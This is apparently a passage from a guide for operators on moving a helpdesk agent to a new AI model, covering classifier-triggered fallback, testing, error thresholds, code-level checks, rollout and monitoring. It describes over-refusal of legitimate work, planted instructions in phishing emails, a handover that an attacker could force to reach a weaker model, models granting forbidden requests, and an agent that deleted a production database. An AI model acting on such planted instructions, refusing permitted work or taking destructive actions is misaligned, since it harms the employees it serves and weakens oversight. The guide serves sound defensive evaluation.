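Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that a notice appears and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. Operators who use the API have to turn fallback on, and they have to do so in every request. The feature is still in beta, and Anthropic documents it as follows:

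1. The harness sends the request to the new model with a "fallbacks" setting. This is either the word "default" or a list of up to three models.
2. If a classifier stops the request, the API picks another model. Under "default" it uses the one Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal, and with a list it takes the next model in order.
3. The API runs the same request on that model within the same call, so the harness receives one response.
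4. If every model on a list declines, the harness gets the last model's refusal.
5. The "model" field names the model that answered, and a record called "usage.iterations" lists every attempt.

A "reasoning_extraction" stop has no recommended fallback. Neither Claude Haiku 5.5 nor batches support the fallback setting. A batch item that includes it returns an error, so the company can't test its fallback by submitting all 500 cases as a batch.

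Other gaps come from the operator's own software. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in a guide for developers, warn that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and leave out the fallback setting. They add that when one of several agents in a session gets a refusal, only that agent moves to the fallback model. Model calls that a tool makes need their own setting.

### Default routing or a named list

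Default routing needs no upkeep, but Anthropic can change its recommendations without the operator doing anything, and it doesn't publish the routing for each model. The operator might learn that a different model was answering its employees only by reading the "model" field in its logs.

The routing has changed since Fable 5 launched in June 2026, when the API could fall back only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. By November, Anthropic's apps were sending cyber requests from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, but were sending biology requests and requests about developing large language models to Opus 5. If the API's default routing is similar, an operator who works in both cybersecurity and biology would be running three models.

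A named list of fallback models lets the company test them before they answer anyone. Anthropic recommends a list to operators who want to pin a model they have qualified. The list can include only models that Anthropic permits as fallbacks for the first model, and the API publishes which models are permitted. The request must also be valid for every model on the list. If a fallback model lacks a feature that the harness uses, the API rejects the request immediately, even if no classifier would have stopped it.

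A list of fallback models also goes out of date as models are retired. Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter, reported that Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, after which calls to them would return errors. Somebody has to check the retirement date of each model on the list. For the helpdesk, that check is worth doing to know which model will read its phishing emails, so the company names its old model as the only fallback.

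### A conversation that changes models

For about an hour after a handover, the API sends later turns straight to the model that answered. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids a predictable second stop, because the email that caused the first one is still in the conversation. But sticky routing is only best-effort, and the new model may get the conversation back at any time. An employee who asks about an email before lunch and returns in the afternoon could get replies from the new model, then the old one, then the new one again.

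Turns that go straight to the fallback model lack the usual handover marker because no model declined them. They still appear in "usage.iterations", so the company should build its logs from that record.

A classifier can also stop the new model partway through an answer. If the harness waits for complete replies, the API drops the partial answer and the fallback model starts from the beginning. If the harness streams the reply, showing it as the model writes, the employee may already have read part of the answer. The fallback model then continues from where the new model stopped.

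The fallback model receives only the text of the partial answer, without any tool calls the new model had started, and it usually can't read the new model's reasoning. Anthropic tells operators to drop these unfinished tool calls from the conversation. If the harness has already carried one out, the fallback model has no record of the action and may repeat it. For example, if the new model opened a ticket for the security team just before the classifier stopped it, the fallback model may open another. A duplicate payment would be more serious. The harness should hold every tool call until the response has ended and discard those that come before the handover.

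### Why the model's own refusals don't trigger a retry

Only a classifier stop triggers the fallback. If the new model is overloaded, over its rate limit or returning a server error, the harness receives that error. The harness also receives any refusal the model writes in its own words. A written refusal has no label that software could act on, which is probably reason enough for Anthropic not to send the request to another model.

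For most agents, it would be a mistake for the company to build its own retry for written refusals, with a judge model to spot them. The retry would also send the old model requests that the new model was right to refuse, and a forbidden request would then succeed if either model granted it. In the must-refuse set, the new model granted 5 of 120 requests and the old model granted 2, so a harness that tried both would grant between 5 and 7.

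Retrying requests that the classifier stopped has a milder form of the same problem. Of the must-refuse cases, 26 ask the agent to write or improve a phishing email, which both the model and the classifier help to prevent. With fallback on, a request that the classifier stops goes to the old model, and the outcome then depends on that model's training and any filter it has.

### Six hundred emails a day

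Suppose the helpdesk handles 10,000 requests a day, of which 3,000 are phishing analyses. At the rates in the must-complete set, the classifier stops 20 per cent of the analyses, or 600, and the model itself declines 5 per cent, or 150. The API can retry only the 600 that the classifier stops. If the old model handled every retry correctly, the share of all requests lost would fall from 7.5 to 1.5 per cent.

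There is little evidence that the old model would reliably handle the emails that the classifier stops. It succeeded on all eight that were tested, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent, or nearly 190 emails a day. The company should collect more of these emails and run them on the old model.

Capacity also limits retries, because a vendor caps how many requests an organisation can send to each model in a given time. If the classifier stops 90 emails in the busiest hour and the old model's limit leaves room for 60 retries, the API returns the other 30 as refusals without retrying them. Busy hours at a helpdesk often begin when somebody sends the same phishing email to hundreds of employees, so those 30 people would get no verdict when they most need one.

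Sticky routing makes the shortage worse because follow-up questions also go to the old model. If each of the 90 employees asks two follow-up questions within the hour, the old model needs capacity for 270 requests. Requests that the new model declines still count against its limit, so the company has to plan capacity for both models.

The company can ask for a higher limit on the old model, or queue the overflow and tell employees to leave the email alone until they get an answer. Resending immediately would hit the same limit. Anthropic advises operators to log each refusal and each answer from a fallback model as separate events, and to raise an alarm when the two counts diverge. In this example they would differ by 30.

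The cost depends on the category of refusal and when it happens. If a classifier stops a request before any output, the operator pays only for the old model's answer when the category is "cyber", and for both attempts when it is "bio" or "frontier_llm". For "reasoning_extraction", the operator pays for the refusal, and the API won't retry the request. If a classifier stops an answer midway, Anthropic charges for the input and the output so far, whatever the category. These terms can change. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for any stops that came before output.

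Switching models during a long conversation adds another cost. Vendors charge less for text that a model has recently processed and stored in a cache, but each model has its own cache, so the new model has to store the conversation again. According to Bricken and colleagues, storing a conversation costs 1.25 or 2 times the ordinary input price, while reading it from the cache costs a tenth of the ordinary price. Anthropic refunds the difference when a refusal causes the switch, so a customer with a 20,000-token conversation would pay the price of about 2,000 ordinary input tokens instead of 25,000 or more.

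Operators who retry a refused request themselves have to claim this refund. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for selling access to models, they must do so within five minutes and send the same instructions, messages and tool descriptions, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*. Operators who wait longer can still retry, but at full price.

### Testing an agent that runs on two models

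When the new model refuses a request, the API runs the same request on the old model. The operator can change only a few settings for the second attempt, such as the length of the answer and the amount of reasoning. The old model therefore gets the rule about other people's tickets and the advice on forwarded emails that the company rewrote to correct the new model's mistakes. The company approved the old model long ago, but not with these instructions. It needs to run all three test sets with the same final instructions on both models and on conversations that move from one model to the other.

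| Run | Fallback | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New model alone | Off | How often the classifier stops work and how often the model declines it |
| Old model alone, with the new instructions | Off | Mistakes that the rewritten instructions cause in the old model |
| The agent as employees will use it | On | Forbidden requests that the old model grants after a classifier stop |
| Conversations handed over midway, in both directions | Staged by the testers | Repeated tool calls, and restrictions that one model observed and the other doesn't |

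Testers can simulate a handover without triggering the classifier by cutting a saved conversation from the new model after a tool result, removing the reasoning and having the old model continue. This is especially useful for testing cases with conflicting instructions. For example, the new model may have identified a planted instruction in an email and rejected it in its reasoning. The old model receives the same email without that reasoning and has to identify the instruction again.

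Attackers may also be able to influence which model reads their email. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an email full of attack code can cause a handover without the employee typing anything suspicious. In the invented example this wouldn't help the attacker, because the old model resists planted instructions better than the new one. But OpenAI's published scores rose with each generation, and with models like those, an attacker would gain from reaching the older, less resistant one.

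### What other vendors do with flagged requests

OpenAI reroutes requests in some products but not others. In Codex, when requests to GPT-5.3-Codex looked like suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI sent them to the less capable GPT-5.2. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user reports that Codex became slower and felt different to work with one afternoon in February. He found GPT-5.2's name only after switching on detailed logs. OpenAI later added a notice to Codex.

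After repeated flags, OpenAI could also reroute all of an account's requests, not only the flagged ones, until the user went through its verification programme or the restriction ended (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). An operator who ran a must-refuse set from an ordinary account could therefore have had their everyday work handled by the older model. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to move to checking requests individually in most cases.

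For its API, OpenAI describes errors and temporary loss of access, but no substitute model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex, so what an operator learns from one may not apply to the other. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a newer safeguard that affects long tasks, a monitor on its GPT-6 Astra models that watches for unauthorised actions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action. In the API, the task stops, and the operator's harness has to finish or undo whatever the agent left half done.

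OpenAI disclosed the rerouting in ChatGPT less openly. In September 2025 it began testing a system that sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that users were not otherwise told about the switch.

Google's Gemini models don't appear to have an equivalent feature for sending refused requests to another model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that blocks the response, clears its content and reports a reason. Operators who want to retry the request on another model have to write the retry code themselves.

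A vendor can also restrict a model covertly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on its use for AI research. Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June, the day after the launch, that the company had withdrawn the policy after researchers and developers protested. An operator can detect a hidden limit only by checking the quality of the model's work.

### When Fable 5 disappeared

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, two days after that report, Anthropic received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that evening that it was cutting off all its customers from both models to be sure of complying. In its post of 30 June, it added that it had no reliable way to check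 nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Operators had almost no warning. The notice on Anthropic's status page, which the outage tracker IsDown (2026) copied, is timestamped 12:50 am on 13 June. If that is UTC, the notice appeared about three and a half hours after the letter arrived.

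The letter gave no detailed reason, and the fullest account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic says that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, could do the same. Press reports cited by Engadget (2026) agree that the order followed warnings from Amazon and add that other companies had raised concerns.

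The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after it had been unavailable for nearly three weeks. Customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer.

The retry for refused requests did not help operators during the suspension. Claude Marketplaces reported that new sessions in Anthropic's apps moved to another model, but API calls to Fable 5 returned errors. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that requests to Fable 5 were also failing for customers of Netlify, a web hosting company. The "fallbacks" setting retries requests that a classifier stops, so it does not handle these errors. Operators needed a separate rule in their own harness that sent all work to another model when the first was unavailable.

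Replacing a withdrawn model takes far more capacity than retrying its refused requests. The helpdesk's old model had room for 60 retries in the busiest hour. If the new model were withdrawn, the old one would have to handle all 10,000 requests a day, an average of more than 400 an hour.

A fallback from the same vendor may fail at the same time. Opus 4.8, the usual substitute, had elevated errors for 42 minutes on 17 June, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), and had problems again on 20 June. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported errors across several Claude models on 23 June. Extra traffic from the suspension may have contributed, but Anthropic's notices give no cause, and Opus 4.8 also had errors on 6 June, before Fable 5 came out, according to an earlier notice.

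A model from another vendor would protect against both problems, but it has different labels for instructions and different refusal signals, and it would have to be tested on all three test sets. The helpdesk company could reasonably let its staff handle requests during an outage of an hour, but it would need a better plan for one lasting three weeks.

Fable 5 also came back with a stricter filter. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Although the name was the same, an operator who had tested Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June needed to rerun the must-complete set before going back to the model.

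## Approving the switch and watching for later changes

Across the 500 cases, the helpdesk's old model behaved correctly in 480 (96 per cent) and the new one in 470 (94 per cent). A company that required only an overall score of at least 93 per cent would approve the new model, even though it failed a quarter of the phishing analyses and disclosed a colleague's ticket four times. Adding easy cases can also raise the overall score without fixing any of these faults. If testers added 500 simple printer questions and the new model answered them all correctly, its score would rise to 97 per cent.

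### A separate limit for each error

Over-refusal and missed refusals need separate thresholds because they hurt different people. An employee whose phishing report the agent refuses to handle can call the IT department, but one whose ticket it shows to a colleague may never find out. A higher success rate on printer faults does not help the second employee.

Every threshold implies a judgement about how serious an error is, so the company could instead state those judgements openly and pick the model with the lowest expected harm. That requires knowing how often each kind of request arrives and how much harm each error does, and the company knows neither for ticket disclosures. Fixed limits can block an upgrade that would have done more good than harm, but somebody with authority can then grant a written exception with an expiry date. With an average, good results elsewhere can offset the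 same failure without anybody deciding to allow it.

Whoever has to answer for an error should set its limit, and should do so before seeing the results. The team that runs the upgrade is a poor choice because it wants the new model and soon learns which limits that model would pass. The helpdesk company's limits and final results, like its other numbers, are invented:

| Error | Who sets the limit | Limit | New model, first test | Final setup |
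|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing analysis not completed | Head of IT support | 5% | 10 of 40 | 2 of 120 |
| Other legitimate task not completed | Head of IT support | The old model's 9 of 260 | 5 of 260 | 6 of 260 |
| Genuine instruction ignored | Head of IT support | The old model's 5 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Colleague's ticket disclosed | Data protection officer | None, with a check in code | 4 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
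| Somebody else's password reset | Head of security | None, with a check in code | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Phishing email written or improved | Head of security | 1 of 26 | 1 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Planted instruction followed | Head of security | The old model's 4 of 50, and none that leads to an action | 9 of 50, two with a call to the password tool | 3 of 50, none with a tool call |

A limit of "none" needs a check in code because testing can't show that the rate is zero. After 24 clean cases, the true disclosure rate could still be about 12 per cent. The new model at first failed the password limit despite 30 clean results because the tool didn't check whose account it was resetting. The old model also fails both limits, so the company should correct the password tool and the ticket search at once, whatever it decides about the upgrade.

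The head of security accepts one failure in 26 for phishing emails because a determined employee can get any freely available model to write one. This is a judgement, and another company might reasonably decide otherwise. Limits copied from the old model only ensure that the new model is no worse, so they suit errors that the company has knowingly tolerated.

### Changing the agent around the model

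Because a program can't reliably separate a ticket's solution from the private remarks around it, the company changed what the agent reads. The search tool now gets the employee's identity from the identity service and returns the whole ticket only if the employee owns it. Otherwise, it returns only the field where the technician recorded the solution, with staff names removed, so the agent can't reveal the rest of the ticket.

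Rewriting the standing instructions and correcting a guardrail had fixed all five failures among the other legitimate tasks, but the new search tool then caused six new ones. In some tickets, the technician had left the solution field empty or written only "sorted by phone", and the answer was in the conversation that the tool now withholds. In another, the name filter had deleted the word "Dell" from the repair steps because an employee has that surname. The head of IT support considers six failures acceptable, and the technicians can reduce the number by filling in the solution field.

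The harness withholds the password tool from any session that contains a forwarded email, which limits what an instruction planted in the email can trigger. If an employee has just typed her password into a phishing page and needs an immediate reset, the harness opens a new session with the usual identity check and no text from the email. Tool permissions cannot stop a planted instruction from making the agent call a phishing email safe, so the harness adds a fixed sentence to every "safe" verdict, warning the employee not to enter a password through a link in the email.

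For the phishing analyses, the company decides to send every forwarded email straight to the old model instead of keeping the new model and retrying only the requests that the vendor's classifier stops. The old model completed all 40 analyses and resisted planted instructions better. This also recovers the two tasks that the new model itself declined, which the API would never have retried. The automatic retry stays on for emails that employees paste into the chat.

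With this arrangement, 30 per cent of the helpdesk's traffic gets no benefit from the upgrade, and the company has to pay for enough capacity on the old model and keep testing it. The arrangement is temporary because the old model will eventually be retired. If the vendor grants verified access or improves its filter, the company can test the new model on this traffic again.

### What to run again

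The company should finish rewording the standing instruction before it runs all 500 cases, because the model receives that instruction with every request and a change to it can affect every result. It can then make narrower changes without repeating all the cases each time.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Rewritten standing instructions | All three sets, on both models |
| Phishing analyses go to the old model | Phishing tasks, planted lines in emails, and conversations that move between the models |
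| Ticket search returns less | Disclosure cases, every legitimate task that searches tickets, and the repair-step cases |
| Password tool withheld beside forwarded emails | Phishing tasks, planted lines, and resets that follow a phishing report |
| Password tool checks who owns the account | The 30 password cases and the legitimate resets |

The harness already saves the full request for each test, so the company can check this table mechanically. If the model, request, tool descriptions, tool results and guardrails for a case are all identical before and after a change, its earlier result is still valid. Otherwise, the case needs to be run again. This assumes that the vendor has changed nothing in the meantime, so the company should do all of this within a few days.

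### What speaks for and against rules in code

The main reason to move a rule out of the model is that the rule then survives the next upgrade. The ownership check in the password tool will work the same way with any model, so the 30 password cases will only have to confirm that the check still runs. Cerbos, which sells software for this purpose, makes the same argument in *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol authorization refusals* (2026). Its software evaluates each tool call against a written policy before the call runs, and always gives the same decision for the same inputs and policy version.

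Cerbos gives the example of a programming agent that deleted a company's production database and backups in nine seconds, although its prompt contained the safety rules. It also cites a study of 2,390 prompts from a student cyber defence competition, in which models refused more often when users said they were authorised. Cerbos concludes that a model which misjudges what it should help with is a poor judge of what it may do to live systems. Cerbos has an interest in this conclusion, but it follows fairly directly from the examples, and Cerbos concedes that a policy engine won't stop a model from refusing legitimate work.

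Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies the same principle to dangerous machinery. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce limits on things like speed, force or temperature.

But somebody has to write, test and maintain every rule in code, and the rule can contain mistakes. The password tool was code, and it had a flaw that the old model happened to compensate for. Rules in code are also rigid. The trimmed ticket search can't identify a technician's remark three messages down as the solution, whereas the model usually could.

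The most common problem is false alarms. Suppose the company had left the search tool alone and put a filter on the agent's replies instead. Suppose also that 7 of the agent's replies to the 7,000 daily requests that aren't phishing analyses contain a colleague's private details. A filter that catches all 7 and wrongly holds back only 0.5 per cent of the others would raise about 42 alarms a day, of which 35 are false. Staff tend to stop checking alarms when five out of six are false.

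A sensible way to start is to have a new rule log what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Cerbos suggests doing this for a week, then writing the policy based on what agents actually do. For the ticket rule, however, a week of logging would allow another week of possible disclosures, so the helpdesk company can run the trial on saved conversations instead.

### Running both models on real traffic

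The company can first send copies of real requests to the new model without showing employees its replies, while they keep using the old model. Copying one in ten of the 7,000 daily requests gives 4,900 comparisons in a week. That is enough to measure a refusal rate of 2 per cent to within about 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 points using the 260 test tasks. The company can also copy some phishing emails to the new model to learn when it becomes good enough to take them over.

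During these runs, the new model must be able to look things up but not act. A ticket search can return real results, but the password tool has to be a dummy, or each employee's password might be reset twice. The company can compare the two models' first replies fairly. An employee's later messages respond to the old model's replies, so for each later turn the company has to give the new model the original conversation up to that point and judge only its next reply.

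This comparison is a good way to measure how much legitimate work the agent no longer does. It is a poor test of whether the agent does forbidden work, because employees seldom ask for things like a colleague's ticket, and a week of traffic may include hardly any requests that the agent should refuse. It therefore doesn't replace the must-refuse set. The company also has to pay for two answers to each request while using only one.

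### A gradual rollout

The company then gives the new model to 5 per cent of employees, later to a quarter, and finally to everyone. It assigns models by employee rather than by request, so that no conversation moves back and forth between models. The limits for each error apply at every stage, and the company decides beforehand which result would stop the rollout.

The rarer the faults the company hopes to catch, the longer a stage should last. Five per cent of employees send about 350 requests a day, excluding phishing reports. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 requests, so this stage needs to last nine days. Someone still has to notice the fault when it appears.

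Some faults also appear only under particular conditions. In spring 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle for an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic's listed remedies included gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before reaching more users. A stage of a helpdesk rollout should similarly last long enough to include occasional events, such as the day each month when many passwords expire.

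### Limits of going back

Switching back to the old model restores the old agent only if the company also restores the instructions, tool descriptions and settings that the old model had at approval. The company should save these together under one version number. The checks in code should stay in place after the switch back, since they protect the company under either model.

The old model will also be retired eventually. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and requests to a retired model fail. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates. Anthropic says it will retire Claude Opus 4.8, a common fallback, no sooner than 28 May 2027. An operator that relies on it should have a tested replacement well before then, because 60 days is not long to repeat the work in this example.

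Conversations in progress can lose information when they move back to the old model. According to Anthropic, if a conversation began on Opus 5.5, for example, the API drops that model's reasoning when any model other than Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 takes over. It is simpler to start new conversations on the old model and let open ones finish on the new one, unless the fault is dangerous.

Going back to the old model can't retrieve a disclosed ticket or undo a password reset that let somebody in, so the useful precautions against these errors are the ones taken before the rollout. The vendor may also have changed the filters around the old model since the company approved it, so the company should keep testing that model even when it isn't in use.

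### New behaviour under an old name

An operator can get a different model without choosing one. Anthropic documents that in Claude Code, the short name "opus" selects Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, and that older versions of the program map short names differently. Updating the program can therefore change the model even if the configuration file stays the same. Full model names avoid this problem because, according to Anthropic, a model's weights stay fixed for a given name, even an undated one such as "claude-sonnet-4-6".

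Anthropic warns that the software around the weights, including the safety classifiers, the request routing and the method for choosing the model's words, can change while the model name stays the same. It says an update to this software is the most likely cause when a stable model suddenly behaves differently. Three cases from 2026 show that such changes in behaviour can come from the vendor's filter or from elsewhere.

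Anthropic disclosed Claude Fable 5's limits on AI development work in the model's 319-page system card, but users couldn't see when the limits applied. Goldman reports that Anthropic estimated they would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic. A general test set would almost certainly miss an effect that small, though a company that builds AI training software might have encountered it every day.

After the protests and the apology, Anthropic made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, with a reason on the API. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had hidden its safeguards because people can probe visible ones, so those have to be robust, which takes time, whereas it could aim hidden ones more narrowly and get fewer false positives. The trade-off is real, but Anthropic decided it had made the wrong choice. A visible block is much easier for an operator to deal with, even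 if it happens more often, because the operator can count it, replay the request and send it elsewhere.

The ordinary filters changed just as quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after Fable 5 launched, the question "What is protein?" made it hand over to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. An operator that tested a biology agent that day would have had outdated results within the week.

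Claude Code's problems that spring came from the harness. Besides the caching bug, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, and on 16 April it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in the models.

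The API was unaffected, so an operator calling it directly from its own harness would have seen no change, but one that had built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, would have been affected. Operators using the SDK rely on a supplier for their harness as well as their model, so they need to record the versions of both.

Harness changes can also remove a safeguard that nobody had written down. Pico's *Model Policy Changes Are Silent Breaking Changes* reports that a new instruction in April made agents act immediately where they used to ask a clarifying question. Developers who had treated that question as an approval step lost it. The article promotes a monitoring product and gives no figures for this change, but the risk is easy to see in a helpdesk agent that used to ask "Shall I reset it now?" and might now do the reset without asking.

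The third change was to the rules in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which appeared on 8 October and took effect on 12 November. Most of the update clarifies existing rules, and Anthropic announced no model change with it, so it is weak evidence that behaviour shifted that day. It can still change what belongs in an operator's test sets. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, notes that whoever builds or runs an agent is responsible for keeping its tool use within the policy, even when the agent acts by itself.

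The policy forbids tracking a person's communications without consent, even by analysing data already collected, and rating people's trustworthiness without telling them. A helpdesk that asked its agent to go through old tickets and rank employees by how often they fall for phishing could plausibly break both rules. The policy also became looser in places. Cornelißen points out that it dropped a blanket ban on personalised messages to voters, so an operator of campaign software may have cases in its must-refuse set that no longer belong there. Operators have reason to reread their own content policy whenever a new edition comes out.

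### What to monitor

tianpan.co's *Provider-Side Safety Drift* observes that most teams watch only for wrongful refusals and not for harmful requests that begin to get through. The blog presents no data, but the helpdesk's own results fit the description. A monitoring scheme for the company needs several signals, because each one misses something that another can catch.

Monitoring should start with refusals in live traffic, broken down by category and type of task. When a classifier stops a request, the API's response includes the category. This can be empty, and software has to keep those cases as a separate group. When the model refuses in its own words, a judge model has to assign the category. The type of task matters because twenty "cyber" stops a day may be normal for pasted emails but alarming for printer questions. Rates are more useful than counts because a wave of phishing emails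 raises the number of stops even if the filter hasn't changed. Refusal rates don't show how often the agent granted forbidden requests or how many employees have given up asking.

A fixed weekly test covers some of that gap. The company picks about 100 cases from its three sets, including the 40 phishing tasks, and runs them every week through the same address and kind of key as the live agent. If the phishing refusal rate on the old model rose from near zero to 10 per cent, at least one of the 40 tasks would be refused in 98 per cent of weekly runs. If it rose to 2 per cent, that would happen in only 55 per cent of runs, although 60 employees a day would be affected. Live traffic is better for catching small changes in legitimate work, but the weekly test is better for forbidden requests because it always includes some.

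tianpan.co recommends running such a test daily, and reasons that any movement in an unchanging set must come from the provider. That holds only if the requests go to the bare API. Run through the full agent, the same test also reacts to the operator's own updates, and models sometimes give different answers to an identical prompt. The company should therefore run it both ways and repeat each failure before raising an alarm. Weekly is a compromise, since a filter that changes on Tuesday and changes back on Friday would escape it. But sending forbidden requests every day from a live account might draw the vendor's attention to the account.

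Ready-made software can do much of this. Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records the category of a classifier stop and can run the same tests with or without a fallback model. The company needs both runs because, with the fallback on, the old model may answer every request, and the company would not see that the filter has become stricter.

A record of which model served each request explains many odd results. For each request, the company logs the model it asked for, the model that answered, the versions of the harness, instructions and guardrails, and the request ID. The log shows when a short name has started pointing to a different model, or when half of Monday's conversations went to the fallback model. It couldn't have shown Fable 5's hidden limits, because the same model kept answering under the same name.

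The checks in code give the company a new way to count missed refusals in real traffic, at no extra cost. Every time the password tool blocks a reset because the account belongs to somebody else, the model has forwarded a request that it should have declined. The log of these blocks gives a running count, but only for the rules that exist in code.

| Signal | What should prompt a closer look | What it can't show |
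|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate by category and task type | A jump in one type of work, or a category that is new for it | Forbidden requests that the agent granted, and requests that people stopped making |
| Fixed weekly test | A failure that recurs when the case runs again | Small or brief changes, new kinds of attack, and work outside the set |
| Which model served each request | An unexpected name, or a growing share for the fallback | Changed filters or hidden limits under the same name |
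| Blocks by checks in code | More attempts than usual against one rule | Breaches of rules that only the model enforces |

For those last rules, such as the one against polishing phishing emails, somebody has to read a random sample of conversations each week. Rare breaches are still hard to find this way. If one conversation in 2,000 contains a breach, a reader who samples 100 a week would need about 14 weeks to have an even chance of finding one. This is a reason to put more adversarial cases in the weekly test.

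When a signal changes, the company checks its own changes first, because those are in its log. If it finds none, it runs the weekly test on the bare API and compares the replies with those saved at approval. A difference suggests that the vendor changed something, and the company can send the vendor the request IDs to investigate. Large customers can also ask their vendor to notify them when it adjusts its filters. According to tianpan.co, some contracts include this, but many teams never ask for it.
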